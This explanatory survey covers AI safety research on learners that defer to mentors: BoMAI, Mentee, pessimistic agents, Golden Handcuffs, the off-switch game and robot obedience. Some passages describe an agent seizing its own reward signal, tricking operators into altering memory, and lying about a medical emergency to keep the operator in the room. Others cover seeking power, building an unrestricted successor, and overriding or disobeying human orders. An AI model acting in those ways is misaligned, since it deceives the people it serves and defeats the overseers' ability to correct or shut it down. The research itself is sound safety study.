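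Kosoy's answer is to have the advisor keep a diary that explains each action. The learner takes only actions that the advisor might take, so it would have to keep the diary too. If the advisor would never work on a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, the learner would have to write that explanation before starting. The critic replied that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed that the result is similar, but argued that transparency would then follow from delegation, without a separate technique. The idea's obvious weakness is that an explanation can persuade the advisor without being correct. Kosoy offered no formal analysis of it.

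## Handing control to a mentor at random times

Kosoy's learner calls on its advisor when it can't rule out that an action is ruinous. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors have studied learners that also hand control to a mentor at random times, even when nothing looks wrong. These learners see a reward after each step and, when in control, try to collect as much of it as possible.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, suppose the coffee robot's reward is a rating that the owner types into a tablet. The rating is a good guide as long as the robot makes coffee, but a robot that learned to type in its own ratings would get the top rating without making coffee. Second, a robot that explores by testing every cable in the kitchen may start a fire. In this research, the mentor does the exploring, so the learner only tests unfamiliar things that the mentor chooses to try.

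### Why a learner should not try everything

A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in any world a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best still attainable from its current situation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that, for any event, such a learner eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. The theorem assumes only that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever.

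Suppose the learner touches a live wire five times and never again. In another possible world with the same history up to then, a sixth touch would bring maximum reward forever. The learner does badly in that world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after the sixth touch and every later one. If each touch has a 1% chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%.

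A learner that simply maximizes expected reward under its prior has the opposite problem and may stop exploring too soon. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. After one failure at step 100, the learner is 99% sure that the second action always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, trying it again would lower the learner's expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.455, so it never tries again, even if the action would now give 1.

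### A coin toss before each episode

The learner in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* is called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. A human mentor takes over a whole episode with probability

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant. To find the expected information gain, the learner considers each way an episode with the mentor might go, and measures how far it would change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. It measures this change by the KL divergence and averages over the possibilities.

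Suppose the robot has a new coffee machine and gives equal probability to adding the water before and after switching the machine on. One morning with the mentor would settle the question, so the expected information gain is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With η = 0.5, the mentor takes over with probability 35%. Once the robot is 99% sure, the expected gain is 0.056 and the probability of a takeover falls to about 3%.

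When the mentor doesn't take over, the learner picks the most probable model of the world and maximizes the reward for that episode alone.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that the learner needs the mentor less and less. The information it expects from an episode is at least p times the gain from a mentor's episode. Because p is itself proportional to that gain, the expected information is at least proportional to p². But the learner can't gain more information than the uncertainty U it started with, so

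E[p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …] ≤ η U / (w_world × w_mentor)

where the two weights are the prior probabilities of the true world and the mentor's true policy. With 1,000 equally likely worlds, 1,000 equally likely mentor policies and η = 1, U is 13.8 and the bound is 13.8 million. It allows up to 1.4 billion episodes in which the mentor has at least a 10% chance of taking over. Averaged over all the possible worlds and mentors, though, the same proof gives a bound of 13.8, which allows only about 1,400 such episodes.

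The mentor may have to remain available forever, even if the sum of squares is finite. If p were i^(−0.6) in episode i, the mentor would run about 630 of the first million episodes and would continue to be needed indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues point out that one mentor could serve many copies of the learner. The learner's operators could also dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

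A second theorem shows that the learner's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's. Once the learner has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how much the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if that policy were better than its own. Cohen and colleagues expect the learner to do far better than a human, but they don't prove it.

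Cohen argued in the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that a person should do the exploring because the learner will eventually outperform whoever explores, which ensures at least human performance. He said the more sophisticated automatic methods he had considered were unsafe because they put no limit on exploration. A learner using one would have to try killing everyone, in case doing so produced a large reward.

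### A sealed room for the reward

Even with a safe explorer, the learner could still seize control of its own reward. BoMAI therefore runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. Since the learner maximizes only the current episode's reward, it gains nothing from power outside the room.

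The learner also has to believe this. Suppose it models the reward as whatever number the computer's memory holds. That model predicts perfectly as long as nobody tampers with the memory, but it implies that tricking the operator into altering the memory later would increase the reward. To rule out such models, BoMAI's prior penalizes those that use a lot of memory while an episode is running. This works under the assumption that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

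In the forum thread, Wei Dai gave an example of a reward that goes wrong even in a perfectly sealed room. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the learner will still say no, because after a yes the operator would leave and the remaining rewards would be 0. Cohen replied that the learner can only do tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room, which include giving plausible answers but not necessarily true ones.

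Paul Christiano questioned the value of a guarantee that holds only in the limit. He argued that a bad model that leads to unusual behaviour makes predictions that can fail, and loses probability whenever they do. The learner can therefore act on such models only a limited number of times, with or without the special prior. But one of those times might be a disaster, so a theorem about eventual safety implicitly assumes that nothing irreversible happens first. Cohen answered that his proof rules out the memory-tampering models without the learner ever acting on them, and that the human could run all the early episodes. He conceded that a later period might still have no guarantee.

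### Mentee, a learner without episodes

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* presents a learner called Mentee for tasks that never reset. It decides at every step whether to defer. A single step with the mentor may teach it nothing, for example if the mentor needs 20 steps to reach the cupboard. Mentee therefore estimates the information it would gain from mentor runs of every length m, and defers with probability

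Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, η Vₘ,ₖ / m), summed over m = 1, 2, … and k = 0 to m − 1

Here Vₘ,ₖ is Mentee's estimate, made k steps ago, of the gain from m steps with the mentor. Because these earlier estimates are included, a run that once looked worthwhile may continue to its end. As with BoMAI, the probability of deferring falls to zero, and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

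The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Reward dispensers gave 1 point with probability 75%, and about a fifth of the squares held traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose 6.7% of Mentee's actions.

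The test was small. The learner knew what kinds of square there could be, and its mentor never made a fatal mistake. Another limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and enter a trap that any mentor would have avoided.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the learner cautious when it acts alone. The learner keeps its most probable models of the world, taking just enough for their total probability to exceed a threshold b. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

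Suppose the robot has three models of the coffee machine, with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. A new grinder setting is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while the old setting is worth 0.6 under both. A learner that maximizes expected reward would choose the new setting. With b = 0.95, the pessimistic learner keeps the first two models. Its worst case is 0.1 for the new setting and 0.6 for the old one, so it stays with the old setting. With b = 0.8, it keeps only the first model and tries the new setting.

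Pessimism discourages exploration, so this learner needs a mentor too. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It hands control to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of 0, the lowest possible reward. The mentor's share of control again falls to zero, and the learner's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

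The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any event E simple enough for the learner's models to detect, the true world has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pays 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two. If the twin is among the models the learner keeps, causing E has a worst case of 0, so the learner either does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that

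P(the learner is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − b) / w_twin

where w_twin is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires b = 0.99999999. An initial period under the mentor can help by raising the probability of the true world and its twin before the learner takes control.

The designers don't have to define E or even think of it, and the mentor only has to avoid danger, not recognize it. People may well avoid a complicated, fatal sequence of actions even if they wouldn't recognize it as fatal when a machine proposed it.

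The pessimistic learner doesn't become a copy of its mentor, however high b is. Suppose the mentor chooses with equal probability between two actions, "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from a simpler learner. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The learner can also have several mentors.

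Let V* be the highest value that any policy can achieve according to the learner's beliefs, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. At each step t, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a run, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. If V* is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly drawn mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout.
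3. If neither happens, the learner takes the action with the highest expected value.

To see what the threshold of −1 means, suppose the learner gives probability q to receiving −L forever, whatever it does. Then

V* ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) q

which is −1 or lower whenever q is at least 2/(L+1). With L = 99, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in a mentor. With L just under two million, one in a million is enough.

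The imagined loss doesn't paralyse the learner, because it never occurs. Models that predict −L in the near future keep being wrong and lose probability. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which V* is −1 or lower, over the learner's whole life, is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world. For L = 99, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−1000), this is about 6.9 million steps.

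### How slowly the mentor's share falls

The random rollouts never stop, and they alone keep the mentors busy for a very long time. Near step t, the learner acts for about t^(1/3) steps between rollouts, so if each rollout lasts L steps, the mentors act for roughly L / (L + t^(1/3)) of the time.

| Step | Chance of a rollout starting | Rollout length, γ = 0.99 | Mentors' share, γ = 0.99 | Mentors' share, γ = 0.9 |
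|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% | 56% |
| One million | 1% | 230 | 70% | 19% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% | 3% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% | 0.5% |

With γ = 0.99, the mentors act more than half the time until about step 23 million. At one action per second, the learner reaches step one million after 12 days and step one trillion after about 32,000 years.

The rollouts must be long because the reward from a mentor's strategy may come late. A rollout of this length leaves at most about t^(−1/6) of the discounted future untested, which is 10% at step one million and 1% at step one trillion. A learner that plans further ahead needs longer rollouts, so the share of steps spent in rollouts is much higher for γ = 0.99 than for γ = 0.9.

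### Keeping up with the best mentor

The regret theorem compares the learner at each step with the best mentor, leaving out any mentor that the random draw picks with probability below ε. The shortfall is how much more that mentor would earn from the current situation than the learner will, or 0 if the learner will do at least as well. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls is at most

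T^(2/3) × [ ln T / (4(1−γ)) + 6(L+1)² + 4(L+2)² ln(1/w) / ε² ]

plus terms that grow more slowly. The number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed size therefore grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the plain sum of the shortfalls is at most of order T^(5/6), up to logarithms, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The earlier papers proved only that their learners catch up eventually, without giving a rate.

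The bound's constants are very large. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With one mentor, L = 99, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−1000), T must reach about 2 × 10²² steps before that happens. The learner may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show it.

The benchmark also starts from the learner's current situation, so Plaut and colleagues' objection to such benchmarks applies here too. A learner can fall into a trap and still have low regret, so that danger needs a separate theorem.

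### Simple events that have never happened

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, from the record of actions, observations and rewards, whether the event E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is the same constant for all events, the learner never causes E until one of the mentors has done so.

The proof depends on the learner's prior, which includes every world that a program can simulate and halves a world's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any account of the world that fits the record so far, the prior also contains a version that adds "and after E, the reward is −L forever". The added condition takes about K(E) bits, so this version has roughly 2^(−K(E)) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the evidence can't count against it. If L is large enough, even a small probability of this loss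 lowers the value of any action that causes E to −1 or below. The learner acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses one that causes E.

If E happens for some other reason, the learner immediately hands control to a mentor. For example, the first time a smoke alarm goes off in the kitchen, a mentor takes control and can shut the robot down if necessary. Ebtekar and Cohen see this as protection against the worst cases of a learner exploiting a faulty reward.

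The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. The learner can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n log₂²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences before the learner can cause one.

This inequality also delays the learner's first action. It applies to every event, including the trivial event that the learner takes another step, which happens for the nth time at step n. While the left side is too small, the mentors have to choose every action. If we choose the smallest L that protects against an event whose description is 30 bits longer than that of the trivial event, this lasts for the first 2.4 million steps. If the description is 100 bits longer, about as much information as 12 typed characters, it lasts for more than 10²⁶ steps.

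So for all but the very simplest events, the learner that the theorem covers would not act on its own in any realistic length of time. A program that recognized an injured person in a camera image, for example, would be far longer than 100 bits. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a larger L makes the learner more conservative. They report no experiments, but say that experiments will have to show whether designers can find a useful balance between safety and performance.

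### Can anyone build it?

No computer can run this learner exactly, because its prior covers every possible program and the resulting probabilities are uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the pessimistic learner's approach could restrict the prior to events that a program can detect quickly, although the result would still be very slow. They also cite research suggesting that large neural networks are biased toward simple explanations in much the same way as the prior. If so, developers may be able to approximate Golden Handcuffs with existing methods. But the safety proof relies on the exact weights of very improbable worlds, which an approximation may estimate poorly.

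The mentors also have to be safe. The theorem still holds if a mentor causes a disaster during a rollout, and the learner then becomes somewhat freer to cause the same disaster later. A mentor may also take over halfway through something they would never have started, the problem critics raised about Kosoy's advisor. Ebtekar and Cohen agree that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

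The learner can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so the rule that keeps it from causing a disaster may also keep it from discovering a cure. It can still do better than its mentors by choosing more consistently among familiar actions, as in the coin example, but the regret theorem guarantees only that it will match the best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors if formal verification can show that they are safe. Someone would then have to establish that a capable policy is safe without relying on this method, which is part of the original problem.

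The learner also plans as if it would never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an AI that plans as if its off switch did nothing. Such an AI has no reason to guard the switch, but it may be unprepared when people use it, and it may then seek power to protect its reward. They expect their learner to be more robust because a drop in its own confidence triggers the handover. They leave for future work the problem that the learner might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over from the original learner might have no way to stop the successor.

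## When to follow an imperfect teacher

Ebtekar and Cohen's learner hands control to its mentors by a fixed rule, without weighing how good their judgement is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would choose to leave a decision to a person who may get it wrong. Their game is a small assistance game, so the robot pursues the human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

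### The off-switch game

Suppose the coffee robot is considering throwing out a chipped old cup. Doing so is worth 10 if the owner regards the cup as rubbish and −20 if it was a treasured gift. The robot thinks it is rubbish with probability 0.6, and has these options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, and the owner then either lets it continue or presses its off switch.

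If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Deferring to the owner is therefore better as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43%. The owner has to be more reliable when the robot is more confident.

| Probability that the cup is rubbish | Best option without the owner | Waiting | Waiting pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
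| 60% | 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting for the human's decision is at least as good for the robot as the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns about the action's value from the human's decision without giving anything up, and such information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

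This depends on the owner's decision being linked to that value. If the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning, the value of waiting would fall between the values of acting and switching off, so waiting could never beat the better of the two.

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the researchers also consider a Boltzmann human. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is then

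σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the probability that the human allows the action rises with U. A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. For μ = 1 and rationality β = 1, the gain is about 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 if σ = 1, so the robot acts without asking. If σ = 3, the gain is about 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60, so the robot waits.

A robot that overrides people is sometimes the safer design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning leads an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult.

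A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced what it achieved for the human, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The game also lasts only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

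The human may also know less than the robot about the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player sees only part of the situation. A rational robot always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. If the robot has seen everything the human has, and knows what the human likes, it learns nothing new from the human's decision. The paper also shows that telling the human more, or the robot less, doesn't always make the robot more willing to defer.

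### Obedience against estimated preferences

In the off-switch game, the human only approves or vetoes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order in every round. An obedient robot always carries out the order. Another kind of robot treats all the orders so far as evidence about θ and takes the best action under its estimate.

In the earlier coffee example, a robot that had seen the owner go left, left and right was 67% sure that the owner minded about the rug. If these had been orders, going left despite the third one would gain 1.39 if the owner minds and lose 0.85 otherwise, so disobeying would be worth

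0.67 × 1.39 − 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its average estimate of θ does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, on average. The first robot always obeys only if the human never errs. Over time it learns to follow an order only when the order is the best one. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn θ. For simplicity, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next.

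They also assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Suppose the robot knows only the length of each route and thinks that the reward is this length times an unknown positive or negative weight. Under this model, the best route is either the shortest or the longest. If the owner orders the middle one because a baby is asleep near the shortest, no weight makes that route the best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

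In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with random features, and ten features mattered to the human. A robot that was missing some of those ten features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

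Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates θ. It can use maximum likelihood, which doesn't use a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot, with a limit on how large θ can be, follows the first order whenever some allowed θ would make that order the best. A robot with a prior may refuse even then. If the designer is wrong about how rational the human is, the theoretically optimal robot may act differently, but the maximum likelihood robot won't, because the error changes only the scale of its estimate and not the ranking of the actions.

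The proposed safeguard uses the first of these properties. The robot obeys ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first. If it would have refused more than a small share of them, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

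A robot can learn little from ten orders about a feature that matters only occasionally, such as a baby who visits at weekends. The simulated human also followed the Boltzmann formula, but Milli and colleagues note that real people don't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

A learner can also reserve its questions for cases where it is unsure. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025), the learner asks a fallible expert only when the entropy of its policy exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A policy that divides its choices equally between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, so with a threshold of 0.5 the learner would ask only in the first case. This rule is easy to use but doesn't account for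 the stakes. A robot that was 90% sure about the cup might not ask, even though asking would be worthwhile if the owner's error rate was below 18%.

### Why a less rational teacher can reveal more

Large systems usually learn from many people. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential papers on RLHF treat their raters as a single teacher, although raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A learner that knows who is answering could choose whom to ask.

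*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most rational teacher is often not the best one to ask. Suppose the learner knows that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, but not whether the difference in reward is 1 or 3. A perfect teacher picks A in both cases, so its answer doesn't help to tell them apart. A Boltzmann teacher's answer does help, because the teacher is more likely to pick B by mistake when the difference is 1. If the two cases are equally likely, one answer from a teacher with β = 1 provides about 0.07 bits of information, compared with 0.009 bits from a more rational teacher with β = 4.

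The size of the difference matters when a choice involves trade-offs. Someone may prefer clean restaurants to dirty ones and spicy food to mild, but the learner can't choose between a clean, mild restaurant and a dirty, spicy one without knowing how strong each preference is.

Barnett and colleagues give their learner each teacher's β and a starting probability for every possible reward. For each question, the learner asks the teacher whose answer it expects to make its belief most accurate. The researchers prove that with random questions and teachers whose β is positive and finite, the learner's belief converges to the true reward. This doesn't hold for perfect teachers, whose answers reveal only how the items rank.

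In the experiment, 21 simulated teachers had β values from 0 to 4. The learner asked 100 questions about restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered to vegans. It formed more accurate beliefs when it chose which teacher to ask each question than when it always asked the most rational teacher, always asked the one with β = 1, or asked one at random. At first the learner mostly asked highly rational teachers, who quickly revealed which features were good or bad. Later it asked less rational ones, whose mistakes revealed how much each feature mattered.

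If a teacher's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, for example because the teacher sometimes misreads a menu, the learner will underestimate the difference in value between the two restaurants.

### Paying for answers

Barnett and colleagues' learner only asks questions, while Freedman and colleagues' learner also has to act. At every step it either chooses an option, whose reward it receives but doesn't see, or asks a teacher to compare two items, so each question takes up a step in which it could have earned reward.

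One of their examples is a program that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are on applications and 20% on theory, for an average of 6.6. At another, 20% are on applications and 80% on benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so a professor who always ranks them correctly can't tell the program which conference to recommend.

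The program keeps probabilities for the value of each type of paper and for the mix of types at each conference. It plans by simulating possible future recommendations, questions and answers. In 20 versions of the task, each run 25 times for 1,000 steps, it earned more reward than programs that collected answers for a fixed period and then stopped learning. It also did better than a version that could choose when to ask but not whom, and that version usually failed to find the best conference.

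This comparison shows that avoiding useless teachers helps, but it is weak evidence that a learner benefits from asking less rational ones. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the programs with a fixed schedule asked only the one with β = 0.01. That professor prefers an application paper to a theory paper just 51.7% of the time. Distinguishing a difference of 3 from a difference of 1 would require about 40,000 answers from this professor.

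In a second experiment, the options were two vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. Freedman and colleagues' program identified the better vaccine without ordering many expensive tests. A program that chose treatments at random earned slightly more reward because it spent nothing on tests, but it never identified which vaccine worked.

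A learner can also estimate β instead of being given it. If a teacher picks the better of two items with probability P, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (difference in reward)

Suppose two teachers compare the same pair of items many times, and one picks the better item 73% of the time and the other 88%. The natural log-odds of picking the better item are about 1 for the first teacher and 2 for the second, so the second teacher's rationality, β, is twice the first's, whatever the difference in reward. The learner gets only this ratio, not the size of either β. The method also requires independent answers to a repeated question, and people tend to remember what they said last time.

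Freedman and colleagues have no bound on how much reward their program loses in a limited number of steps, and their method works only for small sets of possible rewards. They also warn that estimates of teachers' rationality could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead the learner to stop consulting some groups. They assume that all the teachers want the same thing, so a person with unusual tastes would look irrational.

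The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many methods assume a teacher is equally reliable on every subject. It describes one 2026 method that chooses the conversation and the rater together.

### Good and bad advice

A learner that sees its reward can discover that its teachers are wrong. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) combines several teachers by majority vote. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote between two actions is right 89.6% of the time. If the teachers all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help.

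The learner mixes this combined policy with its own, much as DAgger does, and gives the teachers less weight in each round. Its regret bound is the bound for learning alone multiplied by

1 − m + ρm

Here ρ is the teachers' regret divided by the regret of learning alone, and m is the smallest weight the teachers receive in any round. With m = 0.5, the bound falls by 40% when ρ = 0.2 and doubles when ρ = 3.

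Because m is the smallest weight, teachers whose influence fades barely improve the bound. In the experiments the weight halved in each of ten rounds, so m was about 0.001, and even perfect teachers would have reduced the bound by only 0.1%. The learner did much better than that with ten optimal teachers, matching the best policy from the start in two mazes and a combination lock. With random or deliberately bad teachers, it learned more slowly than it would have alone but eventually found the best policy. An older method that only selects among the teachers' policies could not overcome bad teachers. The theory excludes traps, however, so in it bad advice can slow the learner but cannot do permanent damage.

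*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) distinguishes an expert who is mistaken from one who misleads. In its simulations, a mistaken expert sometimes showed the learner an outcome of the best action and otherwise an outcome of another action chosen at random. At worst, the learner gained nothing from this expert. An adversarial expert chose its false examples to suggest a different world. When most of the examples were false, the learner did worse than with no expert.

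*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that sends each question to one of several language models. When it requests feedback, it receives a noisy reward for the model it chose. It picks the model with the highest plausible reward, so it also tries models whose rewards are uncertain. Over T questions with feedback on m of them, one of the paper's regret bounds grows roughly as T/√m, so halving the bound on average regret takes about four times as much feedback.

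A learner that never sees a reward relies more on its teacher's quality. Joshi and colleagues show that their voting method's loss exceeds the teacher's by an amount of order √(teacher's loss × log N), where N is the number of candidate rewards. With log N = 20, the earlier formula limits this extra loss to 400 if the teacher loses 1,000 in total, and to about 126 if the teacher loses 100.

### Helping someone who is still learning

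A teacher may not know what they want, unlike the teachers considered so far, who knew but made mistakes. Suppose a robot's owner has always drunk tea, which is worth 0.5 a cup to them. They try coffee once, get a badly made cup worth 0, and drink only tea after that. If coffee is worth 0.8 a cup on average, the owner loses an average of 0.3 every morning. A robot that treats the owner's choices as evidence of a settled preference will keep serving tea indefinitely.

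Chan and colleagues study this problem as a multi-armed bandit, a task in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the human suggests an option and the robot chooses whether to follow the suggestion or pick another option. The human sees the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

If the human already knows the best option and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pick the most frequent suggestion so far. If two options' average rewards differ by 0.5 and the human suggests the better one 60% of the time, Chan and colleagues' bound limits the team's total regret to about 25, however long they continue.

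The same robot can fail with a human who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove that if the human always suggests the option with the best average so far, in some tasks the pair may settle on the worse option permanently. The loss then grows in proportion to time. A better robot tries every option at longer and longer intervals and otherwise follows the most frequent suggestion. The human thus learns what each option is worth, and the average regret per round falls to zero. In the example, the robot would occasionally bring the owner another cup of coffee.

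The tea drinker would have stayed with tea even without help, so this theorem doesn't show that ignoring the human's learning is worse than giving no help. The evidence for that claim comes from Chan and colleagues, who trained robots to assist five kinds of learner in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much total reward changed compared with the human acting alone.

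| How the human learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that ignores learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A human using Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best. The upper credible limit favours options that might turn out well, and researchers use it to model human behaviour. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for a closely related problem, so a robot had little room to improve on it. The robot could avoid any loss by copying the suggestions of a human who uses the index, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss they found to imperfect training.

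A robot that ignored the human's learning made the team do worse than the human alone in every case but one. Using the wrong model of learning could also do harm. A robot that assumed the Gittins strategy reduced the reward of most other learners, while one that assumed the simple strategy in the first row helped all the learners who were not already close to optimal.

A human who switches options after every failure learns badly alone, because even the best option sometimes fails. But the robot can infer from this person's suggestions exactly whether the last choice succeeded, so it can run any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. With the robot's help, this human's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human strategy without help. The more the first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the lower the team's regret tended to be (correlation −0.82).

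Chan and colleagues also tested robots that had to choose between acting and letting the human act. The robots learned to try the options first so that the human could compare them, then to watch what the human chose, and finally to make the choices themselves. All the humans in these tests were programs, and what they did affected later rounds only through what they learned.

### What a learner's choices reveal

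*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks how much an observer who doesn't act can infer about a person's reward. It first assumes only that the person's regret over T steps is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always predicts that the person's last choice was the best has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). In a task with several states, the observer remembers the last choice in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

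Under this assumption, IRL remains ambiguous, so no observer is guaranteed to learn the rest of the reward. Someone who drinks tea every morning may like only tea or like all drinks equally. Whatever the observer predicts, the error grows linearly with time in at least one of these cases.

The observer can learn more about a Boltzmann person whose estimates of the reward improve over time. Such a person keeps choosing inferior options, at rates that reflect how much each option is worth. If the person chooses tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and cocoa 10%, and β = 1, then tea is worth ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69 more than coffee, and coffee is worth ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.10 more than cocoa. Early choices distort these frequencies, but they become a smaller share of the record over time. If the errors in the person's estimates add up to about √T, the observer's errors do too, up to logarithmic factors.

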